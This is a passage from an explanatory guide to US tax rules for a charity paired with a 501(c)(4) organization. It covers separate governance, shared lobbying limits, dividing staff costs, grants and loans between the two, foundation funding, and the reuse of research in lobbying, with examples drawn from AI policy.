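If a pair neglects these formalities, the IRS may treat the (c)(4)'s activities as the charity's, especially if the charity has subsidized them.

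The two organizations should make decisions separately as well as keep separate accounts. The (c)(4)'s board should approve its own budget and decide which bills to support, and its officers should sign its contracts. Someone who runs both organizations should sign a lobbying contract as an officer of the (c)(4), not on the charity's letterhead. Contracts between the two organizations should be in writing. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Affiliated Organizations* warns that informal sharing makes it more likely that one organization's activities will be attributed to the other, and can expose one to the other's liabilities.

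Boards with the same members can meet on the same morning. At 10 a.m., the (c)(4)'s directors might vote to support the AI testing bill and hire a lobbyist, then adjourn. At 11 a.m., the charity's directors would open their own meeting to approve a research budget. Each meeting would have its own agenda and minutes. Schadler and Ratliff add that members of one board may attend the other's meetings as guests, except when it meets in private session.

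The content of the minutes matters most if the (c)(4) works in elections. If the charity's minutes recorded a decision that the (c)(4) should run advertisements against a senator, they would be evidence that the charity directed campaign activity. Thomas and Kindell count the time of a charity's officers and directors among its assets, so the charity could be supporting a campaign even if no money changed hands. They also concede that the IRS would find it hard to prove direction without such documents or reliable testimony from an insider, and write that "the structure alone will rarely establish the control or direction." This should reassure a charity that appoints its (c)(4)'s board, provided that it leaves election decisions to the (c)(4).

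Thomas and Kindell's training text does not bind the IRS or a court. It dates from 2000 and shows how the IRS taught its staff to think, and UT Law CLE's *Summary of Issues for Affiliated Organizations*, a checklist for nonprofit lawyers, describes it as "non-precedential". The text's central advice is more reliable than its details because it follows from *Moline* and *Regan*, which carry much more weight. Schadler and Ratliff point to a 2020 private IRS ruling, about a charity whose for-profit subsidiary ran a political committee, that they consider inconsistent with established law. That ruling isn't precedent either, and it involved a different structure, but it is a good reason to treat the four conditions as a minimum.

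### When affiliated charities share one lobbying limit

Affiliated charities share one lobbying limit, based on their combined spending, if at least one of them has made the 501(h) election. This rule is in Treasury Regulation 56.4911-7, part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Charity Excise Taxes* (2020). Without it, a charity with a $17 million budget could raise its limit from $1 million to $3.4 million by splitting into 34 charities that spent $500,000 each, because each could spend $100,000 on lobbying.

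Two organizations are affiliated if one can control what the other does about legislation, even if it never uses that power. For example, the institute is affiliated with a smaller charity whose bylaws let the institute veto its positions on bills, but not with one that merely chooses to adopt the institute's positions. The rule applies only if the charities are affiliated for at least 30 days of the year.

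One charity can also control another through its board, but the test for this differs from the Form 990 test. Suppose two of the institute's directors sit on the smaller charity's five-member board. If the smaller charity's bylaws require three votes to take a position on a bill, the two directors can neither pass nor block a position, and the charities are not affiliated through their boards. If the bylaws require four votes, the two can block any position, so the charities are affiliated. They are still not related for Form 990 purposes, because two directors are not a majority of five.

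If one organization's representatives make up less than 15 percent of the other's board, the two are not affiliated through their boards, whatever the voting rules. One shared director on a seven-member board is about 14 percent, which is below the threshold. On a five-member board, one director is 20 percent and could create an affiliation if decisions must be unanimous. The definition of a representative is narrower than the list on Form 990. It covers an organization's directors, officers, senior paid staff and formal designees, but not a junior researcher who sits on the other organization's board without being formally designated.

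A pair is useful for lobbying because a (c)(4) cannot belong to the combined group, which includes only organizations eligible for the 501(h) election. The institute can control its (c)(4) completely and still keep its own $1 million limit, while the (c)(4) can spend any amount of the money it raises itself on lobbying.

A (c)(4) can still cause two charities to share a lobbying limit. In one of the regulation's examples, a (c)(4) controls two charities, one of which has made the 501(h) election. This common control makes the charities an affiliated group, although the (c)(4) is not a member. If the institute's (c)(4) controlled both the institute and a new public education charity with a $2 million budget, the new charity would add nothing to their combined limit, though on its own it could have spent $250,000 on lobbying.

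## Sharing staff and dividing costs

A new (c)(4) can rarely afford a full staff, so it usually relies on the charity's people, office and equipment. Many (c)(4)s would not exist without this arrangement, according to NLA's primer on cost-sharing agreements. The (c)(4) must pay what Schadler and Ratliff call "at least its full share" of the cost of the staff, equipment and office space it uses, so that the charity does not subsidize it.

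The rule protects only the charity. If the (c)(4) pays more than its share, the excess is in effect a gift to a charity with the same mission, which the (c)(4) may make freely. If it pays less, the charity has spent its own money on the (c)(4)'s work, and the IRS may treat the shortfall as lobbying or campaign intervention by the charity. Schadler and Ratliff therefore advise the (c)(4) to overpay when an expense is hard to divide. It may even pay the whole rent and let the charity use the office for free.

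"Full share" normally means cost, which includes wages, benefits and a portion of overhead. Nonprofit Law Blog treats cost as the minimum and a market rate as an alternative. The two can differ a lot. For example, a consulting firm might charge $300 an hour for a policy director who costs the charity $111. Charging the market rate better protects the charity against a claim that it subsidized the (c)(4), but it produces a profit, which may be taxable.

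The IRS has not prescribed a formula for dividing costs, but paired organizations should be ready to show how they do it. A commentary titled *Informative, Strange PLR* describes an applicant for 501(c)(3) status that planned to share staff, equipment and facilities with a social welfare organization. The applicant gave the IRS no shared-resources agreement, and the IRS rejected the application because it provided too little information about the applicant's activities.

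### Who employs the shared staff

Often the charity employs everyone and bills the (c)(4) for the staff time it uses, much as a consulting firm would. The (c)(4)'s board decides which legislation to support, while the charity, as the employer, has the right to direct how its staff do the work. Livingston (2020) explains in *Shared Employment, Reporting of Compensation and Its Implications for Exempt Organizations* that this right points to an employment relationship even if the organization never exercises it.

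Under the example agreement in Schadler and Ratliff's guide, the charity alone pays the staff, withholds their taxes, and handles workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. It adds up each person's hours for both organizations to see whether it owes overtime, and the (c)(4) reimburses its share.

This arrangement works well for lobbying, which a charity may do itself in limited amounts. It is less safe if the (c)(4) supports candidates. Nonprofit Law Blog describes an aggressive view and a conservative view. On the aggressive view, the charity can supply any service as long as the (c)(4) pays fairly for it. On the conservative view, the charity cannot sell campaign work to the (c)(4), just as it cannot sell it to a candidate. Ellinger-Locke, Efthymiou and Graham, in *Rules of the Game*, advise groups to use a charity's staff only for activities that the charity may legally do. In *Private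 Letter Ruling 202005020* (2020), the IRS ruled against a charity's plan to provide staff for a political committee, even with reimbursement, though Schadler and Ratliff report that many practitioners disagreed with the IRS's reasoning.

The (c)(4) can instead employ everyone and bill the charity. It then directs the staff and has the employer's duties, and its own employees can do its election work. NLA notes that some groups with election programs move their staff and systems to the (c)(4) to limit the charity's liability. The (c)(4) may charge the charity less than cost, or nothing. But it must not charge the charity for time the staff spent on (c)(4) work, because the charity would be subsidizing the (c)(4).

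Employees may prefer to be employed by the charity, because the federal Public Service Loan Forgiveness program, which cancels some student debt, generally covers employees of charities but not of (c)(4)s. Charities are also exempt from federal unemployment tax, but the (c)(4) owes it on its payroll.

One person can also hold a part-time job at each organization. In Nonprofit Law Blog's example, an employee works 30 hours a week for the charity and 10 for the (c)(4). Each organization directs the employee's work during its own hours, pays its own wages and applies its own benefits policy, so neither has to bill the other for salary. However, a 10-hour job may not provide enough hours to qualify for a retirement plan. CAPLAW's *Tax Issues When Sharing Employees* (2021), a guide for community action agencies, warns that two employers who share control over the same work may both be responsible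 for overtime. An eligible employee who works 30 hours for one and 15 for the other could then be owed overtime for five of the 45 hours.

Two payrolls can also raise the tax on high salaries, because each employer separately owes Social Security tax on wages up to an annual cap. The cap was $128,400 in 2018 and has risen since. With the 2018 cap, two organizations that each paid half of a $200,000 salary would together have owed 6.2 percent of the full amount, or $12,400, while a single employer would have owed about $7,960. The employee can claim a credit for any excess tax withheld from their pay, but the employers cannot recover their extra tax.

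A closely connected pair can avoid this by naming one organization the "common paymaster", which pays the shared staff and computes the tax as if it were the only employer. A pair qualifies if it meets any one of these tests:

- At least half of one organization's directors sit on the other's board.
- At least half of one organization's officers are also officers of the other.
- At least 30 percent of one organization's employees also work for the other.

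The board test for using a common paymaster is slightly easier to meet than the Form 990 test for related organizations. A pair can use a common paymaster if two of the (c)(4)'s four directors sit on the charity's board, whereas the Form 990 test requires a majority. The pair must designate the paymaster in writing, and the arrangement covers only people who work for both organizations. A charity that acts as paymaster must pay unemployment tax on the wages for (c)(4) work.

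A shared employee's job titles should match the staffing arrangement. Livingston treats holding a separate public position at each organization as a sign that a person has two employers. If the charity's policy director is also the (c)(4)'s president, the two organizations will struggle to argue that the (c)(4) is only buying the charity's services. According to CAPLAW, IRS rules also require an organization to treat its officers as employees.

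### A sample cost-sharing agreement

Alliance for Justice's *Sample Agreement*, a 2012 template, is for a charity that employs the staff and bills a (c)(4). It also covers mailing lists and trademarks.

The (c)(4) pays all direct costs, meaning whatever the charity spends on its behalf, including staff salaries and benefits, contractors' fees, travel, postage and printing. Where feasible, the (c)(4) contracts with vendors itself, which keeps those costs out of the charity's accounts. Timesheets or other reasonable records determine its share of each salary. If an employee spends a fifth of her hours on the (c)(4)'s work, the (c)(4) pays a fifth of her salary and benefits.

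The (c)(4) pays the same share of the charity's total overhead as the share of total staff hours the charity charged to it. Overhead includes rent, insurance, internet access, equipment, legal expenses, and administrative staff costs that the charity has not already billed directly.

The two organizations divide the cost of joint fundraising in proportion to the money each receives. If an appeal costs $9,000 and raises $60,000 for the charity and $30,000 for the (c)(4), the (c)(4) pays $3,000. This method can undercharge the (c)(4) when its half of the appeal raises little. If the same appeal raised $90,000 for the charity and nothing for the (c)(4), the (c)(4) would pay nothing, even though half the appeal promoted its lobbying. Schadler and Ratliff also accept an equal split when an appeal gives both organizations roughly equal emphasis, which would protect the charity better in this case.

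The (c)(4) must pay at least quarterly, based on detailed invoices. Amounts more than 30 days overdue accrue interest at 1 percent a month. Alliance for Justice separately advises a (c)(4) to reimburse costs paid on its behalf, such as salaries and rent, within 30 to 60 days, but acknowledges that the IRS has set no clear period.

Quarterly billing doesn't fit that advice well. A charity that paid its staff at the end of January, sent an invoice in early April and received payment 30 days later would wait about three months for its money. Monthly invoices are safer. NLA reports that some cautious groups have the (c)(4) pay in advance, so that the charity never finances the (c)(4)'s work.

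Another clause covers adverse IRS findings. If the IRS determines that the (c)(4) paid less than fair market value, the (c)(4) must pay the difference. If the IRS taxes the payments as income from an unrelated business, the (c)(4) must cover the charity's tax, penalties and interest. The clause protects the charity only to the extent that the (c)(4) still has money. An audit can come years after the work, when a (c)(4) that raised money for one bill may have spent it all.

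The newer agreement in Schadler and Ratliff's guide is stricter about timing. The (c)(4) has 30 days to pay each invoice, and the charity may charge interest after 60. The two organizations must review their method within 90 days of the end of each fiscal year and keep records for at least seven years. If the charity concludes that the division of costs could endanger its exemption, it may act on its own judgment. The (c)(4) must make up any underpayment the IRS finds. The agreement doesn't expressly cover tax on the payments, so a pair that adopts it may want to add the older version's clause on that tax.

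### A worked bill

Suppose a charity has overhead of $600,000 and ten employees who each work 1,800 hours a year. Three of them also work for its (c)(4). The salaries in the table include benefits.

| Employee | Salary | Share of time for the (c)(4) | Hours for the (c)(4) | Direct cost to the (c)(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy director | $200,000 | 50% | 900 | $100,000 |
| Researcher | $150,000 | 20% | 360 | $30,000 |
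| Communications officer | $120,000 | 30% | 540 | $36,000 |
| Total | | | 1,800 | $166,000 |

The (c)(4) used 1,800 of the charity's 18,000 staff hours, or 10 percent, so it owes $60,000 of the overhead. Its bill for the year is $226,000, or about $18,800 a month.

Suppose the policy director still spends half the year on the (c)(4)'s lobbying but records only 25 percent of the year. The direct cost falls by $50,000, to $116,000. The (c)(4)'s recorded hours fall to 1,350, which is 7.5 percent of the total, so its overhead charge falls to $45,000. The bill is now $161,000, and the charity has given the (c)(4) a $65,000 subsidy without transferring any money. The invoice would still match the timesheets.

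The result also depends on whose hours count. The 2012 agreement divides the (c)(4)'s hours by those of all staff, including administrators whose salaries are already part of overhead. Suppose three of the ten employees are administrators. Their work supports both organizations, but the formula counts all their hours as the charity's. The agreement in Schadler and Ratliff's guide avoids this by counting only program staff. The (c)(4)'s share would then be 1,800 of 12,600 hours, or about 14.3 percent, and its overhead charge would rise from $60,000 to about $85,700. Program hours are the better measure for a charity that employs many administrators.

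Other measures can be reasonable. Schadler and Ratliff mention dividing overhead by payroll, which would charge this (c)(4) more if the people it uses earn more than the charity's average. The two organizations can also divide rent by use of space. In an example from Nonprofit Law Blog, the charity has exclusive use of 50 percent of an office, the (c)(4) has exclusive use of 10 percent, and they share the rest. If the (c)(4) pays for its own 10 percent and half of the shared 40 percent, it pays 30 percent of the rent. If it accounts for only a tenth of the staff hours, this split would favor the charity and therefore be safe.

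A pair should choose its method for dividing costs before the year begins. If it waits for the totals and then picks the method that produces the smallest bill, it will have trouble defending the choice as reasonable.

### Timesheets and hard cases

Each organization's share of staff costs depends on the hours employees record. CAPLAW recommends weekly timesheets and a schedule that clearly divides their time, such as Monday, Thursday and Friday for the charity and Tuesday and Wednesday for the (c)(4). Employees should also use each organization's own email and phone for its work.

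The full-share rule still applies when schedules change. If the charity needs the policy director on a Tuesday, the (c)(4) can pay for the day as a gift to the charity. If the (c)(4) needs the director on a Monday because a committee has moved up a vote, it must pay for the extra time, which costs about $889 in salary for an eight-hour day.

Schadler and Ratliff would let a pair use a fixed percentage for someone whose division of time is steady and well documented. Staff whose projects change often should keep timesheets indefinitely. A policy director will usually be in that group, because lobbying work depends on the legislative calendar. NLA advises pairs to reconsider their percentages when moving between election and non-election years.

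The guide's sample timesheet has separate codes for educational work, direct lobbying, grassroots lobbying, election work, administration and fundraising. The codes matter even for hours charged to the charity, because it must also track its own lobbying. The pair can divide the cost of a receptionist who answers calls for both organizations by counting the calls or by keeping time records for a representative trial period.

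Some work is hard to assign to either organization, and the IRS has given little specific guidance. A cautious pair can start from the full-share rule when deciding how to divide the cost of that work.

**Meetings.** If staff spend 30 minutes of a two-hour meeting on the (c)(4)'s campaign for an AI testing bill, everyone present can record a quarter of the time for the (c)(4). A meeting with a Senate aide may be impossible to divide if the policy director presents the charity's research and then asks for a vote on the bill. In that case, the (c)(4) should pay for the whole meeting. In the worked example, an hour of the director's time costs about $144, including overhead, so overpaying costs the (c)(4) much less than arguing about the division later.

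Nonprofit Law Blog recommends dividing the cost of each trip according to its purposes and activities. If a researcher's $1,200 trip includes two days at a research conference and one day of lobbying, the (c)(4) might pay $400. But if the researcher would not have gone without the lobbying, and attended the conference only because it was nearby, the (c)(4) should pay for most or all of the trip. The organizations should divide the researcher's travel time the same way as the fare.

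**Paid leave.** The two organizations should split the cost of an employee's leave in proportion to the hours the person works for each. A full-time employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year, so someone who works 1,800 has 280 hours of holidays, vacation and other leave. If the charity charged the (c)(4) for the policy director's time at $200,000 divided by 2,080, or about $96 an hour, 900 hours would come to about $86,500. The charity would then pay for some $13,500 of leave that the director earned by working for the (c)(4). Applying the 50 percent share to the entire salary avoids this. For a long absence, such as parental leave, the organizations can use the employee's usual split over the preceding year.

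Under both agreements, the (c)(4) can use the charity's staff only when they are not busy with the charity's work. If a researcher has a quiet week between two charity projects, the charity should pay for it. But if the charity keeps a lobbyist on its payroll mainly because the (c)(4) will need one when the legislature returns, the (c)(4) should pay for the lobbyist's idle time as well as the hours worked. A monthly minimum charge would cover the idle time.

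Suppose the policy director, who earns $200,000, spends 1,800 daytime hours a year on the charity's work and another 200 hours in the evenings drafting the (c)(4)'s lobbying plans. If the evening work is part of the job, the salary covers all 2,000 hours, and the (c)(4) owes 10 percent of it, or $20,000, even though the charity pays no extra wages for the evenings. If an hourly employee earns overtime by working late for the (c)(4), the (c)(4) should pay the overtime premium too.

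A researcher who knocks on doors for a candidate on Saturday as a private citizen does not need to record the time on a timesheet. Thomas and Kindell recognize that a charity's officials have a First Amendment right to take part in politics as individuals, and can even form a political organization, but they must not use the charity's assets, including its facilities and equipment, or act in its name. The canvassing would be much harder to call personal if the charity's director told the researcher to go, or if the researcher organized it from a work email account.

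### When the IRS might tax the reimbursement

A charity generally pays no tax on income from its mission, but it may owe tax on income from an unrelated business. A charity that bills its (c)(4) every month for staff time could appear to be running a staffing business. The tax applies if the work is a trade or business, is done regularly, and is not substantially related to the charity's exempt purpose.

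Services that a charity provides to its (c)(4) at cost can still count as unrelated business. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 72-369* held that regularly providing managerial and consulting services for a fee is an ordinary commercial business, even though the organization involved served only exempt organizations and charged them cost. The Tax Adviser explains that a charity's services generally count as related only if they further its exempt purposes or are priced substantially below cost. A charity in a pair can't safely rely on below-cost pricing, because selling staff time to the (c)(4) at a steep discount would be a subsidy.

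That leaves the argument that the work itself advances the charity's mission. Simpson Thacher's *Taxation of Income from Services Provided to Other Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2008) summarizes a private ruling about a community trust that planned to sell services to other grant-making organizations. The IRS considered help with grant-making related to the trust's purpose, so those fees were not taxable. Fees for administrative and clerical services were taxable, partly because such skills are not unique to charities. By the same reasoning, a charity could more easily argue that payments for a researcher's study of AI testing are not taxable than make that argument about payments for bookkeeping. The policy director's lobbying is harder to classify because it may advance the charity's mission, but the law limits how much lobbying a charity can do.

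The charity might also argue that sharing costs is not a business. The IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 1222040* (2012) treated the sharing of staff, services and expenses within a group of retirement communities as a matter of accounting between closely related organizations. The IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201636042* (2016) reached a similar result for a charity that let a charitable trust take part in its endowment and recovered only the actual management costs. These rulings give limited support to a pair that bills at cost. Neither is precedent, and every organization in the retirement group was a 501(c)(3), so the IRS did not have to consider a (c)(4) that lobbies.

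Even if a charity loses these arguments, the tax on an at-cost bill should be small. Under Treasury's rules in the *Code of Federal Regulations*, an organization can deduct the part of a salary that it reasonably allocates to an unrelated business. The charity in the worked example would have $226,000 of income and about $226,000 of costs, leaving almost nothing to tax. A 10 percent markup would produce a profit of $22,600 and a tax of about $4,750 at the 21 percent corporate rate. A charity that charges a much higher market rate could owe considerably more.

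The amount of staff time a charity sells may matter more than the tax. CAPLAW notes that leasing employees is not an exempt activity and warns charities that lease staff to a for-profit company not to let the leasing become substantial. A charity that sells a tenth of its staff time to its (c)(4) has little reason to worry. If the share grew toward half, the IRS could question whether the charity still operated mainly for charitable purposes, and the (c)(4) would do better to hire its own staff.

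## Moving money between the two organizations

A pair can also move money by grant or loan, which is much easier from the (c)(4) to the charity than the other way. The (c)(4) can give the charity as much as it likes. Charitable work counts as social welfare, so a (c)(4) that pays for the charity's research on AI testing is still pursuing its own exempt purpose. But once the charity has the money, it must follow the rules for charities when spending it or sending any of it back.

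Money that the charity sends to the (c)(4) must still serve charitable purposes. Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), a charity can fund a non-charity without endangering its own exemption if it limits the money to specific projects that further its own purposes, keeps control and discretion over how the recipient uses it, and keeps records of that use.

### Three kinds of grant

A general support grant lets the recipient spend the money on anything. A charity may not make one to a (c)(4), according to *Practitioner Perspectives on Using § 501(c)(4) Organizations for Charitable Lobbying* (Fei and Gorovitz, 2019).

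A charity may make a grant earmarked for lobbying if the lobbying furthers its charitable purposes and a written agreement ties the money to a specific project. The grant counts against the charity's own lobbying limit in the year of the grant, so it doesn't increase what the pair can spend on lobbying. Fei and Gorovitz write that a (c)(4) with no other income would not be worth the effort of forming.

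Such a grant can still help with timing. Suppose a charity with a $2 million budget has spent only $100,000 of its $250,000 lobbying limit by December, all on direct lobbying. It can't carry the unused $150,000 into the next year, but it can grant that amount to its (c)(4), which may save the money until Congress takes up an AI testing bill. The charity should leave some margin, because its limit depends on its spending for the whole year.

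The charity also has to consider which kind of lobbying the grant will count as. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a grant earmarked for direct lobbying counts as grassroots lobbying, except for any part the charity can show the recipient spent on direct lobbying. If the (c)(4) hasn't spent the $150,000 when the charity files its return, the charity can't yet show that any of it went to direct lobbying. It might then have to count the full amount as grassroots lobbying, which would put it $87,500 over its $62,500 grassroots limit.

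*Navigating the Gray*, a Bolder Advocacy fact sheet from Alliance for Justice, advises charities to state how much of a grant is for each kind of lobbying or to require the (c)(4) to report back. Requiring a report is safer because the grant's treatment under the regulation depends on how the (c)(4) actually spent the money.

The third kind is a controlled grant, which pays for a specific project that involves no lobbying. If the charity keeps records showing that the (c)(4) used the money for that project, none of the grant counts as lobbying.

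### How an unrestricted transfer counts as lobbying

A charity might instead send its (c)(4) money with no conditions. If the charity has made the 501(h) election, Treasury Regulation 56.4911-3(c)(3) determines how much of the transfer counts as the charity's own lobbying. The rule covers most transfers in which the charity gives a noncharity that lobbies more than it receives in return. It works in this order:

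1. The transfer counts as grassroots lobbying, up to the amount the recipient spent on grassroots lobbying.
2. Any remainder counts as direct lobbying, up to the amount the recipient spent on direct lobbying.
3. Anything still left does not count as lobbying.

Suppose the charity transfers $200,000 to a (c)(4) that spent $120,000 on grassroots lobbying and $300,000 on direct lobbying. The first $120,000 counts as grassroots lobbying. The remaining $80,000 is less than the $300,000 the (c)(4) spent on direct lobbying, so all of it counts as direct lobbying.

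This order disadvantages the charity, because its limit on grassroots lobbying is much lower than its limit on direct lobbying. The (c)(4) spent more than twice as much on direct lobbying as on grassroots lobbying, yet 60 percent of the transfer counts as grassroots.

The table shows how four versions of the $200,000 transfer would affect the charity with the $2 million budget if it did no other lobbying that year. The tax is 25 percent of the charity's lobbying spending above its limits.

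| Form of the transfer | Grassroots lobbying | Direct lobbying | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | $120,000 | $80,000 | $14,375 |
| Earmarked for direct lobbying, with proof of use | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Earmarked for direct lobbying, without proof | $200,000 | $0 | $34,375 |
| Controlled grant | $0 | $0 | $0 |

To apply the rule, the charity needs to know how much its (c)(4) spent on each kind of lobbying, under Treasury's definitions. The IRS doesn't otherwise require a (c)(4) to separate its lobbying from its educational work, so before transferring anything, the charity should ask the (c)(4) to keep these figures.

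An unrestricted transfer can still endanger the charity's exemption, because the rule only measures lobbying. If the (c)(4) had spent $50,000 on lobbying and $150,000 on advertisements for a Senate candidate, only $50,000 of the transfer would count as lobbying. But the charity might have paid for the advertisements, and it could lose its exemption as a result. The regulation expressly leaves open whether a charity can make an uncontrolled grant and remain exempt.

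### Loans and underpriced services

A loan at a market interest rate, with adequate security, is an exchange of equal value, so the counting rule shouldn't apply. The regulation doesn't mention loans, but an interest-free loan would probably count as a transfer of the interest the charity gave up. At a market rate of 8 percent, that would be $16,000 a year on a $200,000 loan.

The regulation covers services sold below market value. If a charity sells $10,000 of services for $2,000 to a (c)(4) that lobbies, it has transferred $8,000. In another of Treasury's examples, a charity and a noncharity each pay half of the $100,000 cost of a shared employee who spends three-quarters of his time on the noncharity's work, so the charity has in effect transferred $25,000. The noncharity spent $5,000 on grassroots lobbying and $25,000 on direct lobbying, so the charity must count $5,000 of the transfer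 as grassroots lobbying and the remaining $20,000 as direct lobbying.

The regulation values services at the greater of their cost and fair market value. Read literally, this could be a problem for a charity that bills its (c)(4) at cost when the market rate is much higher. But Treasury's shared-employee example uses only cost, which supports the usual practice of billing a (c)(4) for its full share of costs.

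### A controlled grant for a public report

Suppose the charity wants the (c)(4) to use the $200,000 to write a public report on how well outside testers detect dangerous behavior in AI models. The charity could write the report itself, but the (c)(4) may already employ the right people. To qualify as a controlled grant, the money must be limited to a specific project that furthers the charity's nonlobbying purposes, and the charity's records must establish that the (c)(4) used it that way. A written agreement could include these terms:

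- The (c)(4) will spend the money only on the report, under a budget of $130,000 for researchers, $40,000 for outside reviewers and $30,000 for publication.
- It will not use any of the money for lobbying or campaign intervention.
- It will track the grant separately in its accounts and let the charity inspect them.
- It will send the charity quarterly spending reports and a final accounting.
- It will return any money that it does not spend or that it uses for another purpose.

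The charity should keep the agreement, its board's approval, the spending reports, the researchers' timesheets, the reviewers' invoices and the finished report. It could pay half the grant at the start and the rest after checking the first spending report.

If the timesheets showed that a researcher had spent $15,000 of paid time drafting an AI testing bill, the charity should ask for that money back immediately. The regulation doesn't specify whether misusing part of a grant makes the rest count as lobbying too. The report itself could favor a bill if it qualified as nonpartisan analysis.

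A controlled grant can still help the (c)(4) lobby. If the (c)(4) had planned to pay for the report itself, the grant frees $200,000 of its own money for lobbying. Fei and Gorovitz describe this as a legitimate use of such grants. The rules govern how the (c)(4) uses the charity's money.

### What a private foundation must do

A private foundation can also fund a (c)(4), but it must exercise "expenditure responsibility." According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation first investigates the (c)(4)'s history, managers and practices thoroughly enough to assure a reasonable person that it will use the money properly. An officer, director or trustee of the (c)(4) then signs a commitment to repay misused funds, report every year and let the foundation inspect its books. The commitment must also bar the (c)(4) from using the grant for lobbying, elections or voter registration drives.

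Every year until the (c)(4) has spent all the money, the foundation must collect the (c)(4)'s reports and describe the grant on its own annual return, Form 990-PF, according to the IRS's *Reports to the Internal Revenue Service*. These duties also apply to loans.

If the foundation fails any of the requirements, it owes a 20 percent tax on the grant, or $40,000 on a $200,000 grant. One foundation left a grant off its return, and the IRS ruled that the grant was taxable even though the foundation later filed a corrected return. But if a (c)(4) diverts the money, the foundation can still meet its obligations by taking reasonable steps to recover it and suspending further payments.

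Expenditure responsibility does not let a foundation pay for lobbying, either directly or through a (c)(4). A foundation that earmarked a grant for lobbying would owe the 20 percent tax, and a further 100 percent if it failed to correct the expenditure. In Fei and Gorovitz's experience, foundation grants to (c)(4)s are quite rare.

Giving to the charity in a pair is simpler for the foundation. A general support grant to a public charity is not taxable even if the charity later spends it on lobbying, as long as the foundation did not earmark it for that purpose, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*. A foundation may also support a specific project that includes lobbying if its grant doesn't exceed the nonlobbying part of the budget. For a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying, one foundation could give up to $400,000. Two foundations could fund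 the whole project, including the lobbying, by giving $250,000 each.

The charity could then use part of a general support grant to make a lobbying grant to its (c)(4), but the foundation must leave that choice to the charity. Under *Grants to Organizations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a foundation loses its protection against being treated as the (c)(4)'s funder if it names the (c)(4) as the eventual recipient or has an agreement, even an oral one, that lets it make the charity choose the (c)(4).

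### Why many donor-advised funds decline

A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes a deduction when paying money into the account and later recommends grants from it. Under the U.S. Code (2014), a grant from the account to a (c)(4) is taxable unless it is for a charitable purpose and the sponsor exercises expenditure responsibility. The sponsor owes a tax of 20 percent of a taxable grant, and a manager who knowingly approves one owes 5 percent, up to $10,000.

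The statute doesn't specify whether lobbying can be a charitable purpose here. In 2023 the Treasury Department and the IRS proposed rules that would exclude it, so money given to a (c)(4) for lobbying would always be taxable. An interest-free loan would count as a grant. If a donor arranged for the fund to pay a charity that would pass the money on to its (c)(4), the IRS could treat the two payments as one. The rules were still not final in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*.

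Many sponsors therefore decline to make grants to (c)(4)s. Even for a small research grant, the sponsor would have to investigate the (c)(4), obtain its written commitments and collect reports, and would owe the tax if it made a mistake. A grant to the charity in the same pair requires none of this work.

### Why a donor cannot deduct a gift passed through the charity

A donor cannot deduct a gift to the charity that is earmarked for lobbying. If the donor with a $5 million income gave the charity $1 million on the understanding that it would send the money to its (c)(4) for lobbying, the donor would lose the $341,250 tax saving. A company that made the same arrangement could not deduct the gift as a business expense either.

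The result depends on who decides how to use the money. The donor keeps the deduction if they give without conditions and the charity's board later chooses to make a lobbying grant within the charity's limit, but the board must have a real choice. Tax Notes reproduces an IRS ruling about a charity whose board reviewed each funding request, required recipients to account for the money, and could refuse any grant in its "absolute discretion". A charity would have given up that discretion if it had promised in an email to forward the $1 million.

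The charity can also put its own exemption at risk. In *Determination Letter 201511033* (2015), the IRS revoked the exemption of a charity that funded a network of schools abroad. It also found that donors could not deduct their gifts, because the charity had acted as a conduit without enough discretion and control over the money. The case did not involve lobbying, but a charity that automatically forwarded gifts to its (c)(4) would face the same objection.

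Fei and Gorovitz suggest that a (c)(4) ask such donors for a smaller gift, equal to what a deductible gift would have cost them after tax. For the donor with the $5 million income, that would be $658,750, and the (c)(4) could spend all of it on lobbying.

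## Using research, names, websites and mailing lists in common

A charity can give its (c)(4) much besides money and staff time. The (c)(4)'s lobbyists can cite the charity's research, use a version of its name and write to its supporters. If the two organizations are careless about this, the charity could have to report lobbying it didn't plan for, or its logo could appear next to an endorsement.

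A hypothetical charity with a $2 million budget, which has made the 501(h) election, spends $120,000 on a report about how to locate advanced AI chips after export. Its researchers want to know whether the US government could tell if a buyer had moved chips to a country barred from having them. One possible method is to time a chip's replies to servers at known locations, because a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. A hypothetical Senate bill would require chipmakers to support such checks.

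### When the report is nonpartisan analysis

The researchers choose to discuss the Senate bill in the report and conclude that Congress should pass it. To remain nonpartisan analysis, the report must deal fairly with the case against the bill, including the cost to chipmakers and the ways smugglers might defeat the checks.

The Code of Federal Regulations also limits how the charity may distribute the report. The charity can hold conferences, brief journalists and give copies to legislators, but it may not direct the report only to people interested in one side of the issue. For example, it could post the report online and send it to aides of both parties, but could not send it only to groups already campaigning for the bill.

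The report may name three undecided senators on the committee, because the exception allows this weaker form of encouragement. If it also gave their phone numbers, it would lose the exception and become grassroots lobbying.

The (c)(4)'s lobbyists can take the charity's finished report to Senate offices without making the research behind it count as lobbying. In one of Treasury's examples, an organization writes safety standards for electrical wiring and occasionally lobbies states to make them law. The cost of that lobbying, including travel and photocopying, counts as a lobbying expense, but the cost of the research does not.

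### How later use can reclassify the report

Using the report in grassroots lobbying is riskier. On September 15, the (c)(4) emails it to 40,000 people and asks them to call their senators. Under the subsequent-use rule in Treasury Regulation 56.4911-2, the charity may have to count the cost of the report as grassroots lobbying, even though the published version contained no call to action.

The rule covers only material that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it, so it would not cover a purely technical report. It also covers only costs that the charity paid less than six months before the material was first used with a direct call to action. If the charity paid $20,000 at the end of each month from January to June, the January and February payments would be too old to count. The other $80,000 would put the charity $17,500 over its $62,500 grassroots limit, and it would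 owe $4,375 in tax. If the (c)(4) had waited until the following January to send the email, none of the cost would have counted.

The charity can also avoid reclassification if its primary purpose in preparing the report was not lobbying. It meets this test under a safe harbor if it makes a substantial distribution of the report, without the call to action, before or at the same time as the (c)(4)'s email. For nonpartisan analysis, what counts as substantial depends partly on how the charity and similar groups normally distribute their studies. For a one-sided report, the nonlobbying distribution must be at least as extensive as the lobbying distribution, which here means at least 40,000 people.

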